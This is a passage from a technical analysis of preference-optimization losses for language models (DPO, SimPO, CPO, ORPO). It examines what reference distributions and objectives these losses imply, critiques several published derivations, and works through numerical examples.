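which they treat as a constant and identify with SimPO's target margin. If U gives every response the same probability, γ is zero. If U is uniform over tokens, γ is β log|V| (|y_l| − |y_w|), which is 207β in the example, −207β if the longer response wins and zero if the lengths match. Neither version gives the same positive margin for every pair.

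Wu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection in a remark on why winning and losing responses would have different probabilities under a uniform policy. They answer that the reward model scores the winners higher, so the selection probabilities differ. But this seems to confuse the probability of writing a response with the probability of selecting it as the winner. π_ref is only the probability of writing the response, which can't depend on whether it is later selected. Wu and colleagues themselves say that the uniform assumption lacks a solid theoretical foundation, though they use U in their own method.

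### A length penalty as a change of reference

The extra term for the per-token uniform reference has the same form as a length penalty that researchers have added to DPO on purpose. Park and colleagues start from the KL-regularized objective and subtract α|y| from the reward, where α sets the cost of each token. The optimal policy becomes

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for r and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the DPO margin. They say this gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter response won and less to the others. The loss for the per-token uniform reference has the same term, with β log|V| in place of α.

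One can also group the length factor with π_ref instead of with the reward. The penalized method is then DPO with an unpenalized reward and a new reference proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(−α|y|/β). The two readings are exactly equivalent because the new reference's normalizing constant depends only on the prompt. Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025) take this second view in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*. They derive a DPO loss for an arbitrary prior and recover existing methods by choosing the prior. For length-penalized DPO, the prior decays exponentially with length. Their printed formula omits the penalty weight, but matching the two losses term by term gives the reference above.

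With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, both among the values that Park and colleagues tried on the Helpful and Harmless data, the new reference reduces a response's weight by about 10% per token. An extra 20 tokens reduce the weight to 14% of its original value. For Reddit summaries, their strongest combination was α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, which multiplies the weight by e^(−10) per token. This is close to the per-token uniform reference's factor of e^(−10.4), although the penalty is applied on top of a supervised model's probabilities.

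The next table shows four losses applied to the earlier pair, in which a 100-token response is preferred to a 120-token one and both average −1 nat per token under the policy. We assume β = 0.1 and, in the rows with a supervised reference, that both responses also average −1 nat per token under the reference.

| Loss | Margin | Implied probability that the shorter response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reference-free loss | +2.0 | 88% |
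| DPO, supervised reference | 0 | 50% |
| DPO, supervised reference and length penalty α = 0.01 | −0.2 | 45% |
| DPO, per-token uniform reference | −18.7 | less than one in 100 million |

With the supervised reference, the length effect cancels because each token lowers the log-probability by the same amount under the policy and the reference. Deleting the reference removes this cancellation. Using the per-token uniform reference instead overcorrects by a wide margin, because every token then lowers the reference log-probability by 10.4 nats, including predictable tokens that lower it by almost nothing under a supervised model.

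The different meanings of "uniform" fit on one scale if we give each string y the weight exp(−c|y|). Setting c = 0 weights every string equally, and c = log|V| gives the per-token uniform reference. The weights have a finite sum only if c is greater than log(|V| − 1), because |V| − 1 ordinary tokens can fill each position before the end token. The per-token uniform reference is barely above this threshold, which is why strings drawn from it are so long on average. If c is noticeably smaller than log|V|, we need a maximum length to get a probability distribution.

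On this scale, the plain loss is DPO with a per-token uniform reference plus a reward bonus of β log|V| for every token. With β = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the bonus is 1.04 per token, about 100 times the 0.01 penalty that Park and colleagues used to keep responses short.

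## The reference distributions implied by SimPO, CPO and ORPO

The per-token uniform reference fits the plain loss badly, but it fits SimPO almost exactly. SimPO, the method of Meng and colleagues, divides each log-probability by the length of the response:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

The target margin γ is a positive constant. Meng and colleagues report good results with β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. They normalize by length because a model trained on the unnormalized loss has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences whenever the preferred response is longer, which they warn can make the text degenerate.

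For each of SimPO, CPO and ORPO, we look for the reference distribution, if any, that turns DPO into the loss used in practice. Researchers have published several answers, not all of them correct. As before, |V| and |y| count the end token, and derivations without a cited source are our own.

### Length normalization and the per-token uniform reference

DPO also has a length-normalized version, in which the score of a response is (β/|y|) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The per-token uniform reference gives a response the probability |V|^(−|y|), so it adds

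−(β/|y|) log π_ref(y|x) = (β/|y|) × |y| log|V| = β log|V|

to the score. This amount is the same for every response, whatever its length, and it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. SimPO with γ = 0 is therefore exactly length-normalized DPO against the per-token uniform reference.

A reference that gives every string the same probability doesn't work for SimPO. Each of N strings has log-probability −log N, but SimPO divides this by the response's length, so the terms for two responses of different lengths don't cancel. For the earlier pair, with a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 120, this reference adds about 4.1 to the margin in favor of the shorter response when β = 2 and responses are capped at 120 tokens. So "uniform" has to mean equal probability per string for the plain loss and per token for SimPO.

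This still doesn't connect SimPO to a reward objective, because length-normalized DPO isn't connected to one either. In DPO, the term β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses. Dividing by |y| makes it differ between responses of different lengths, so it no longer cancels and the substitution that produced the DPO loss fails.

### The objective behind length normalization

Length normalization does have an objective of its own. Set γ = 0, let the responses form a finite set Y, and suppose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward r. With unlimited data on every pair, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by exactly as much as the rewards do, which means that (β/|y|) log π(y|x) = r(x, y) − c for some number c that is the same for every response. Solving for the policy gives

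π*(y|x) = exp(|y|(r(x, y) − c)/β)

As c rises, the sum of these terms over Y falls steadily from infinity to zero, so exactly one value of c makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy maximizes

J(π) = (E[|y| r(x, y)] + β H(π)) / E[|y|]

To prove it, note that |y|(r(x, y) − c) equals β log π*(y|x). For any policy π, then,

E[|y| r(x, y)] + β H(π) − c E[|y|] = E[β log π*(y|x) − β log π(y|x)] = −β KL(π ‖ π*)

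and dividing by the expected length gives J(π) = c − β KL(π ‖ π*)/E[|y|]. No policy can score above c, and only π* reaches it.

If the model writes one response after another and every token of a response y earns a reward of r(x, y), the objective J is the long-run average reward per token plus β times the entropy per token. In the maximum-entropy objective, both quantities are per response.

The same proof covers length-normalized DPO with any reference if we replace β H(π) with −β KL(π ‖ π_ref). For the per-token uniform reference, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is log|V| × E[|y|] − H(π), so the two versions of J differ only by the constant β log|V|, and the KL penalty is again equivalent to an entropy bonus, this time per token.

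Suppose response A has one token and response B has two, both have reward 0, and β = 1. The condition e^(−c) + e^(−2c) = 1 then gives c = 0.481, so A has probability 0.618 and B has 0.382. The plain loss would give each a probability of one half, which scores only 0.693/1.5 = 0.462 on J. If B's reward rises to 0.2, so that 55% of raters prefer B, the optimal policy still generates A 55% of the time. B does have the higher average log-probability per token (−0.40 against −0.60), but the SimPO optimum guarantees only that this average ranks responses in the same order as their rewards. When lengths differ, the mismatch between a response's reward and its probability of being generated can return.

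The ratio objective has an advantage over reward plus entropy when every finite string has the same reward. Reward plus entropy then has no maximum, but the ratio objective's formula for π* gives each token a factor of 1/|V|. This is the per-token uniform distribution, and it requires no maximum length.

Length normalization doesn't solve the problem of junk strings, though. For one good response to be as likely as all the junk strings of its length combined, its reward must exceed each of theirs by about β log|V|. With β = 2 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this gap is 20.7, so raters would have to prefer the good response to any given junk string by about a billion to one. For a 100-token response, SimPO with β = 2 requires the same reward gap as the plain loss with β = 0.02.

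Çağatan and Akgün add length normalization after their derivation by scaling the temperature with response length, and say that this does not alter the underlying connection. But Z(x) cancels in their derivation only because both responses share one temperature. They are right that normalization doesn't follow from reward plus entropy, but it does follow from a different objective with a different optimum.

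Their own reinforcement-learning runs seem closer to that other objective. They subtract (β/|y|) log π(y|x) from a learned reward and train on the result. A policy gradient that does not differentiate through this combined reward stops changing the policy once the combined reward is the same for every response, which is the condition for π*.

### The target margin as a uniform reference

Wu and colleagues claim in the AlphaDPO paper that a uniform reference also explains the margin. In their theorem, they first put a uniform distribution U into the DPO loss and collect the reference terms into a constant γ, the step we examined earlier. They then switch to length-normalized rewards, obtain the SimPO loss, and conclude that SimPO is a special case of DPO.

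The second step divides the policy's log-probabilities by length but leaves γ unchanged. If we also normalize the reference terms, each becomes −β log|V|, so they cancel and γ is zero. γ is also zero without normalization when every string has the same probability. A uniform reference therefore accounts for SimPO's length normalization but not for its margin.

We have already rejected Wu and colleagues' defense of a nonzero γ, which seems to confuse the probability of writing a response with that of selecting it. The usual values of γ are also too large for the reference to be close to uniform. They put γ/β between 0.2 and 0.75, so the geometric mean of the reference's per-token probabilities would have to be 1.2 to 2.1 times as high for each winner as for the loser. If both responses are 100 tokens long, the winner would have to be at least e^20, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as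 the loser.

Their underlying complaint about DPO is more reasonable. They plot log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) during training and find that it fluctuates at random, which suggests that the supervised model barely distinguishes winners from losers. A reference with a constant positive gap would have to be defined using the preference labels, although it looks better than the supervised model.

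Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this claim in *ξ-DPO* and write γ as β times the difference between the reference's two length-normalized log-probabilities. That difference varies from pair to pair, while γ is fixed. They infer that γ should be smaller for low-gap data, in which winners and losers have similar rewards, and they tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with SimPO. Lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on low-gap data, but the win rate hardly changed on high-gap data (31.5% to 30.2%).

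However, Fan and colleagues used β = 2 for the low-gap data and β = 10 for the high-gap data. To meet the margin, the policy needs a gap of γ/β in average log-probability. This required gap ranged from 0.5 to 3 on the low-gap data, but only from 0.1 to 0.6 on the high-gap data. The difference in sensitivity may therefore come from β rather than from the data.

### Why no fixed reference can reproduce a margin

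A reference that produced the margin would have to give the winner a length-normalized log-probability exactly γ/β higher than the loser's in every pair. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, then A must lead B by γ/β and B must lead C by γ/β, so A leads C by 2γ/β. But raters presumably also prefer A to C, which requires that lead to be γ/β. Both can hold only if γ = 0. Two raters who disagree about a single pair cause the same contradiction, because each response would have to lead the other by γ/β.

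Many datasets happen to avoid these contradictions. For their instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues generated five responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and kept only the best and the worst, which leaves one pair per prompt. A reference with the required gap can be constructed for such data, but doing so requires knowing which response won each pair. The supervised models used as references in DPO don't have this constant gap.

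The optimum of the loss also shows that a margin is not a reference. Let d be the difference between the scores of two responses, and let a share q of raters prefer the first one. The expected loss on the pair is

−q log σ(d − γ) − (1 − q) log σ(−d − γ)

When raters are evenly split (q = 1/2), replacing d with −d leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is also convex, so its minimum is at d = 0. If γ came from a reference that favored the first response, the minimum would be at d = γ, because DPO reproduces the reference's odds when raters are evenly split.

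For other values of q, e^d is the positive solution D of (1 − q)D² + e^γ(1 − 2q)D − q = 0. The table compares the optimal d for γ = 1 with the optimum without a margin and the optimum for a reference that favors the first response by 1.

| Share preferring the first response | No margin | Margin of 1 | Reference gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 2.10 |
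| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 3.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 5.60 |

A reference shifts d by the same amount in every row. The margin shifts d toward whichever response the majority prefers, by almost γ when raters nearly all agree and not at all when they are evenly split. The margin looks like a reference gap only when one response almost always wins, which may be why the two are easy to confuse on datasets with a single verdict per pair.

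Meng and colleagues note that the literature on Bradley-Terry models calls a term like SimPO's margin γ a home advantage, but the comparison isn't quite right. In sport, we know which team is at home before the match, so the two teams' chances of winning still add up to one. SimPO gives the advantage to whichever response lost. When the two responses have equal rewards (d = 0) and γ = 1, it assigns each a 27% chance of winning. The remaining 46% belongs to neither response, and the data contain no ties that could account for it.

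Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, also reject the home-advantage reading, but conclude that the margin is a reference policy after all. They hypothesize a "good policy" whose length-normalized probability is higher for the winner by the same factor in every pair, and assume that it classifies every training pair correctly. (They set this factor to e^γ, but matching SimPO's loss requires e^(γ/β).) Their reference therefore contains all the labels, whereas the one Wu and colleagues use to explain γ contains no information about the responses. Zhao and colleagues' account at least yields a positive γ, but it runs into the contradictions above when a prompt has a chain of preferences or a disputed pair.

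Their evidence is an experiment that added a margin to ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate fell from 42.3% to 39.9%, and the length-controlled win rate barely changed (41.9% to 41.7%). They reason that a home advantage should have helped DPO as it helps SimPO, so the margin must be something else. But DPO with an added margin has the same formula whether we call γ a home advantage or a factor in the reference, so if multiplying the reference by the good policy doesn't help, that counts equally against both readings.

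A weighted mix of the supervised reference and the margin γ did give better results, but it also reduces the weight on the supervised model, so the improvement may not come from γ.

### Priors that move with the policy

Tutunov and colleagues propose a reference for SimPO that matches its loss exactly, including the margin. Their framework, mutual-information DPO, maximizes reward minus a KL penalty toward a prior ζ, which may also be optimized. If ζ can't depend on the prompt, the best choice is the policy's response distribution averaged over prompts. The penalty then equals the mutual information between prompts and responses, which measures how much a response reveals about its prompt.

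To recover existing methods, they instead hold ζ fixed and choose it to match the loss, as they did for length-penalized DPO. For SimPO, with β as the weight of the penalty, the choice is

ζ(y) ∝ π(y|x)^(1 − 1/|y|) × e^(±γ/(2β))

with a plus sign for winners and a minus sign for losers. They state the assumption that this needs: no response may win one comparison and lose another for the same prompt. They have in mind tasks with an absolute standard, such as mathematics problems whose solutions are either valid or not.

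The more serious problem is that ζ contains π, the policy being trained. With such a prior, we can match any loss that compares two scores. If the loss gives response y the score s(y), the prior π(y|x) exp(−s(y)/β) reproduces that score. We therefore can't use a match to determine whether the loss solves a regularized reward problem.

A prior that depends on the policy also invalidates the derivation, which holds the prior constant while finding the best policy. In the extreme case ζ = π, the KL penalty is zero for every policy, so the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward. But the closed-form link would become π(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), which is satisfied by any policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, even if that response is the worst one.

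For SimPO with γ = 0, the closed-form link gives the same policy as the ratio objective. This policy is optimal if we hold the prior fixed at the value computed from that policy, but not if we recompute the prior for each candidate policy. In the two-response example with B's reward at 0.2, the closed-form link gives B a probability of 45%, while maximizing reward minus the KL penalty with the recomputed prior gives about 47%.

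Tutunov and colleagues also point out that optimizing the prior together with the policy gives a loss at least as low as any fixed prior does. This is not much of an advantage, because as long as no response both wins and loses, a prior that makes the losers likely and the winners unlikely can bring the loss close to zero without changing the policy.

AlphaDPO has a moving reference too. Wu and colleagues define it as

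π̂_ref(y|x) ∝ U(y|x) (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^α

and say that α = 0 gives SimPO's uniform reference and α = 1 corresponds to DPO. Substituting it into the DPO loss gives the margin

(1 − α) β log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) + α β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − γ

At α = 1 the policy cancels out of the margin, and the supervised model's term has the opposite sign from its term in DPO. No value of α recovers DPO. Wu and colleagues block the gradient through π̂_ref, so the policy would still receive updates at α = 1, but each pair would keep the same weight throughout training, however well the policy had learned it. The method they train also standardizes the policy-dependent part of the margin across the dataset and normalizes by length. They describe the choice of π̂_ref as heuristic, which seems accurate.

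### CPO's upper bound

CPO adds a supervised term to the plain loss:

L_CPO = −log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) ) − log π(y_w|x)

The first term is DPO with a reference that gives every string the same probability, which needs no further proof. Xu and colleagues nonetheless offer a theorem to justify the term as an approximation to DPO with a much better reference, an ideal policy π_w that matches the distribution of preferred responses exactly. According to the theorem, the DPO loss with π_w as its reference, plus a constant C, is never greater than the first term. Minimizing the first term would then lower an upper bound on that DPO loss.

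The proof sets π_w(y_w|x) = 1 and leaves π_w(y_l|x) anywhere between 0 and 1. Write p_w and p_l for the policy's probabilities of the two responses and ρ_l for π_w(y_l|x). The DPO loss on the pair, plus β log ρ_l, is

log(ρ_l^β + (p_l/p_w)^β)

and since ρ_l is at most 1, this can't exceed log(1 + (p_l/p_w)^β), which is the plain loss. The constant C is the average of β log ρ_l over the data.

The theorem fails if we take the assumption literally. If the ideal policy gives y_w a probability of 1, it must give y_l a probability ρ_l of 0, which makes C minus infinity and the DPO loss infinite. We can repair the proof by letting the reference give y_w any probability ρ_w. The expression becomes log(ρ_l^β + ρ_w^β (p_l/p_w)^β), and the inequality still follows because ρ_w is also at most 1.

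The repaired proof assumes only that π_w's probabilities don't exceed 1, so it works for every reference, including the supervised model, an untrained network, and a policy that favors the loser in every pair. Because the bound holds for all of them, it gives no reason to think that the plain loss approximates DPO with the ideal reference.

The bound is also very loose. In the worked example from the first section, the reference log-probabilities are −70 for the preferred response and −52 for the rejected one, and β is 0.1. The DPO loss is 0.37, the plain loss is 1.31 and C is −5.2, so the theorem guarantees only that −4.83 is at most 1.31. Comparing the losses directly gives a tighter bound. On any pair, the DPO loss minus the plain loss lies between 0 and β log(ρ_w/ρ_l), which is −1.8 here, so the inequality holds for this pair with C = 0. The theorem's bound gets looser for longer responses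 because β log ρ_l falls roughly in proportion to length, even when the reference makes the two responses equally likely and the losses are identical.

A tight bound wouldn't have been enough either. The two losses have different optima, since DPO multiplies the odds by ρ_w/ρ_l and the plain loss doesn't. Xu and colleagues also describe π_w as the policy they want to reach, but DPO with π_w as its reference doesn't reach it. Its optimum is π_w reweighted by exp(r(x, y)/β), which differs from π_w unless all responses with nonzero probability under π_w have the same reward.

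*InPars+* (Krastev, Hamar and colleagues, 2025) uses CPO to train a model that writes search queries, and repeats the claim that CPO approximates DPO by minimizing its upper bound. The bound is correct up to a constant, but it doesn't imply that CPO approximates DPO.

### What the supervised term adds to CPO

Xu and colleagues derive the supervised term from a constraint that keeps the policy close to the distribution of preferred responses, measured by KL(π_w ‖ π). They turn the constraint into a penalty with a weight of 1 and, again taking π_w(y_w|x) as 1, reduce it to −log π(y_w|x). This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over responses the policy generates and so penalizes it for generating text that is unlikely under the reference. CPO's penalty averages over preferred responses in the data, so it penalizes the policy for assigning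 them low probability.

No reference distribution can reproduce the supervised term, −log π(y_w|x). If we multiply the policy's probabilities of both responses by the same factor, the DPO margin stays the same for any fixed reference, but the supervised term changes. Without this term, the loss can decrease while both probabilities fall, as long as the preferred response's probability falls by a smaller factor. The supervised term increases the loss when that probability falls.

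The term also moves the optimum. On its own, it would make the policy give each response with probability equal to that response's share of the wins in the data. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, if all three pairs are equally common, those shares are 53.7% for A, 33.3% for B and 12.9% for C. The plain loss with β = 1 has its optimum at 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and with β = 0.1 it puts almost all the probability on A. CPO's optimum is a compromise between the win shares and the plain loss's optimum, so it depends on which pairs the dataset contains, even with unlimited data. With the plain loss, the mix of pairs mattered only when the model couldn't represent the optimal policy.

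### ORPO's odds

ORPO also combines a supervised term with a comparison of the two responses, but the comparison uses odds. Let P(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) be the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The loss, as Meng and colleagues write it, is

L_ORPO = −log P(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log[P(y_w|x)/(1 − P(y_w|x))] − log[P(y_l|x)/(1 − P(y_l|x))] )

where λ weights the comparison. Each log-odds is log P(y|x) − log(1 − P(y|x)). In length-normalized DPO with β = 1, the score is log P(y|x) minus the reference's average log-probability per token. ORPO thus has 1 − P(y|x) in the place where DPO has the reference.

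This quantity depends on the policy in training and falls as P rises, so it is not a reference policy in any useful sense. For a whole response, the weight is (1 − P(y|x))^|y|. A sensible 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token gets a weight of about e^(−46), while a 100-token string that is no likelier under the policy than random ones gets 0.997. There are about e^1037 such strings, so the weights sum to far more than one, and nearly all the weight is on gibberish.

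A fixed reference can't produce the same loss either. It would add a constant to the margin of each pair, so a small change in log P would always shift the margin by the same amount. In the log-odds, that change is multiplied by 1/(1 − P), which is 1.6 at −1 nat per token and 10.5 at −0.1. ORPO is therefore most sensitive to changes in responses whose tokens already have high probability under the policy.

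Zhao and colleagues use this factor to relate ORPO to SimPO. They show that ORPO's comparison term is at most

−log σ( (log P(y_w|x) − log P(y_l|x)) / (1 − P(y_l|x)) )

which is SimPO's loss without a margin and with a β of 1/(1 − P(y_l|x)) that varies by pair. They assume that the winner already has the higher average log-probability, but the inequality holds without this, because the log-odds are a convex function of log P. This connection seems more informative than a search for ORPO's reference. If ORPO used whole-response probabilities instead of per-token means, 1 − P would be practically 1 for any long response, and the comparison term would be the plain loss with β = 1.

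The comparison term also has an optimum of its own on a finite set of two or more responses. Matching the Bradley-Terry probabilities requires P(y|x) = σ(r(x, y) − c), so

π(y|x) = σ(r(x, y) − c)^|y|

with c again chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. When P is small, this is close to the SimPO optimum with β = 1 and no margin. The supervised term then pulls the policy toward the preferred responses, as it does in CPO. Tutunov and colleagues leave both CPO and ORPO outside their framework. They say that extra constraints could bring the two methods in, but hesitate to add constraints that have no principled basis.

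## What a response's log-likelihood measures when it serves as the reward

CPO, ORPO and SimPO each score a response using some form of its log-likelihood, but they add different terms to it. Researchers have interpreted the plain score, β log π(y|x), as the raters' reward, the response's advantage over what an optimal policy would do, or how likely the model is to generate the response. All three interpretations lead to the same formula, but they rest on different assumptions and differ on which comparisons the formula is valid for.

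### The log-likelihood as a reward

If the policy π is the maximum-entropy optimum for the raters' reward r, then β log π(y|x) equals r(x, y) − β log Z(x), as the entropy derivation showed. Because β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the difference in β log π(y|x) between two answers to the same prompt equals the difference in their rewards.

Every policy π is the maximum-entropy optimum for the reward β log π(y|x), even if π is a supervised model that has never seen a preference pair. So the fact that a policy's log-likelihood is a reward function doesn't show that it is the raters' reward function.

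A response's log-likelihood can't be the raters' reward if no reward fits their preferences. Cyclic preferences fit no reward, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that preferences with a consistent ordering can fail too. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, which are log-odds of 1 each. The Bradley-Terry model then requires log-odds of 2 for A over C, or 88%. If only 73% prefer A to C, no reward fits all three figures. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, minimizing the plain loss gives 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C, and a larger model would do no better.

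A policy with too little capacity causes a different error. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy with one adjustable parameter. The preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but for a large enough β and a suitable mix of pairs, DPO raises the probability of the second-best response and lowers that of the best. The plain loss also depends on the mix of pairs when the policy is restricted, as the earlier example with tied responses B and C showed.

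### The log-likelihood as an advantage

The second account comes from robotics and other problems in which an agent makes a series of choices. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume that people compare stretches of behavior by regret, meaning how much worse each choice was than acting optimally from that point. In their example, an agent earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. A stretch that moves toward the goal and one that moves away both earn nothing if neither reaches it. A model based on reward therefore predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either, while a model based on regret predicts that they prefer the one that moves toward the goal.

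The advantage A*(s, a) of an action a in a state s is the negative of its regret. It equals Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where V* is the value of the state under the optimal policy and Q* is the value of taking action a first. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, these values include a bonus for future entropy, and

A*(s, a) = β log π*(a|s)

This equation has no unknown constant. (Hejna and colleagues write α for β.) Putting it into the regret model gives the probability that a person prefers one stretch of behavior to another:

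p(1 ≻ 2) = σ( Σ₁ β log π*(a|s) − Σ₂ β log π*(a|s) )

where each sum runs over the choices in one stretch. We leave out their discount factor, which reduces the weight of later choices. For text, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token, so the sum is β log π(y|x) and the resulting loss is the plain reference-free loss.

For complete responses to the same prompt, the two accounts agree. An appendix to the 2023 preprint *Contrastive Preference Learning* treats a whole response as one action. The response's advantage is then r(x, y) − V*(x), and V*(x) cancels between the two responses, just as β log Z(x) does. Adding a reference distribution to the same derivation gives DPO. Treating each token as an action gives the same result, because the values of intermediate states cancel when the advantages are summed, leaving the total reward minus V*(x).

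The accounts diverge on comparisons that the DPO derivation excludes:

- **Unfinished responses.** Suppose two partial solutions to a mathematics problem have earned no reward yet, but the value of continuing from the first is higher by 3. The regret model predicts that 95% of raters prefer the first, while the reward model predicts 50%.
- **Different prompts.** Let β = 1. One response has a reward of 5 where V* is 7, and a response to another prompt has a reward of 3 where V* is 3.5. The reward model gives the first response an 88% chance of winning. The regret model gives the second an 82% chance, because it is closer to the best its prompt allows.
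- **Conversations.** Two dialogues may go differently because the user replied differently. The regret model sums log-probabilities over the model's own choices only, so it doesn't credit the model for a lucky reply.

Under the regret model, the plain loss is a valid likelihood for all of these comparisons. Hejna and colleagues name multi-turn dialogue as a possible application, although they knew of no multi-step preference data for language models at the time.

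The evidence that people judge by regret comes mainly from simpler settings. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) finds that regret describes human preferences better than summed reward does, and proves that unlimited regret-based preferences identify the set of optimal policies, which reward-based preferences don't always do. Hejna and colleagues describe the environments in this line of work as simplistic grid worlds. Their main experiments use six simulated robot tasks, with preference labels computed from an expert agent's advantages. With every pair of segments labeled and the robot's state as input, their method had a higher success rate on all six tasks than a baseline that first learned a reward (83.6% against 71.1% at opening a drawer, for example). With images as input, it did better on four tasks, the same on one and worse on one. These results show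 that the loss can work when preferences follow regret, but they don't test whether people's preferences do.

The entropy bonus inside V* also causes a problem for text. Suppose a request for a poem has e^50 equally good answers and a factual question has one. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives each poem a log-probability of −50, so a perfect poem has an advantage of −50. A wrong answer to the factual question, whose reward is 3 lower than the right answer's, has an advantage of about −3. The regret model predicts that raters almost always prefer the wrong answer to the perfect poem. Raters have no reason to penalize a poem for having many equally good alternatives, so comparing log-likelihoods across prompts seems unsafe unless β is very small.

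The robot experiments also used a modified loss, because on finite data many policies minimize the plain one, including some that favor actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a constant between 0 and 1, which lowers the loss for policies that give the recorded behavior a higher probability. They also describe a variant with a learned reference distribution, which amounts to DPO over several steps. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses this variant to learn control policies from existing data, so the advantage account doesn't itself favor dropping the reference.

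### The log-likelihood as a generation score

Meng and colleagues mainly argue that training should score responses the way the deployed model does when it generates text. They point out that beam search (a decoding method that keeps several partial responses and extends the best) commonly ranks candidates by average log-probability per token, which is SimPO's score. This argument requires neither a reward nor a regret model.

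However, chat models often generate text by sampling, and the chance of sampling a response depends on the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, not the average. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9 nats, and another has 50 tokens with an average of −1. The first has the better average, but its total is −90 nats and the second's is −50, so the model is e^40 times as likely to sample the second. The plain score therefore matches sampling exactly. SimPO's score matches a ranking rule used in some forms of decoding, but Chen and colleagues note that there is no clear way to sample from the length-normalized likelihood.

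We can infer little about what the model will write even from an exact match. A 100-token response that averages −1 nat per token turns up about once in e^100 samples, so users will almost certainly never see either response from a training pair. Changing their relative odds helps only if the change generalizes to the responses the model does generate. The generation-score argument gives no reason to expect this, and it applies equally to a loss that makes both responses less likely.

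### Scoring relative to the reference or on an absolute scale

Under DPO, the policy ranks a pair correctly if training has raised the probability of y_w by a larger factor than that of y_l. Under the plain loss, it ranks the pair correctly if y_w is now more likely than y_l. Wills and colleagues call accuracy under DPO's criterion "contextual preference accuracy" and show that if a policy's average DPO loss is within ε of the lowest that any predictor could achieve, this accuracy is within √(2ε) of the best possible. With an excess loss of 0.01, for example, it is at most about 14 percentage points below the best possible.

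Their proof works for any rule that predicts preferences from the sign of a margin, so it also covers the plain loss. For that loss, it bounds accuracy, measured as the share of comparisons in which the policy gives the raters' choice the higher probability. On a single pair, the plain loss is below log 2 (about 0.693) exactly when the policy makes y_w more likely than y_l. Chen and colleagues' similar guarantee for DPO requires the reference to rank the pair correctly already.

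Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, explain what happens when it doesn't. Write δ_π for log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) and δ_ref for the same difference under the reference. The DPO loss is then −log σ(β(δ_π − δ_ref)). Divided by β, it approaches

max(0, δ_ref − δ_π)

as β grows. This is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once δ_π reaches a target, here δ_ref. If the reference prefers the rejected response, the target is negative, and the policy can reach it while still preferring the rejected response.

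The same happens more gradually at an ordinary β. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this premature satisfaction and gives an example with β = 1, δ_ref = −3 and δ_π = −1. The table below shows how that pair changes during training. The weight, σ(−margin), scales the pair's gradient.

| δ_π | DPO loss | DPO weight | Plain loss | Plain weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
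| −3 (start) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

At δ_π = −1, the policy still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one, yet the DPO loss has already fallen by 82%.

A reference that gives every string the same probability, 1/N, sets the target to zero, because δ_ref = log(1/N) − log(1/N) = 0 for every pair. The limiting loss is then max(0, −δ_π), which is positive as long as the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. If the reference is instead uniform over tokens, the target depends on the difference in length and is negative whenever the chosen response is longer. SimPO's target is a difference of γ/β in average log-probability, regardless of the lengths.

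### Whether a negative target breaks the link to RLHF

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if δ_ref > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β for every pair. When this condition fails, the KL-regularized optimum assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, because the reference model's higher probability for it outweighs the reward difference. With a uniform reference, the condition always holds because δ_ref is zero and the preferred response has the higher reward.

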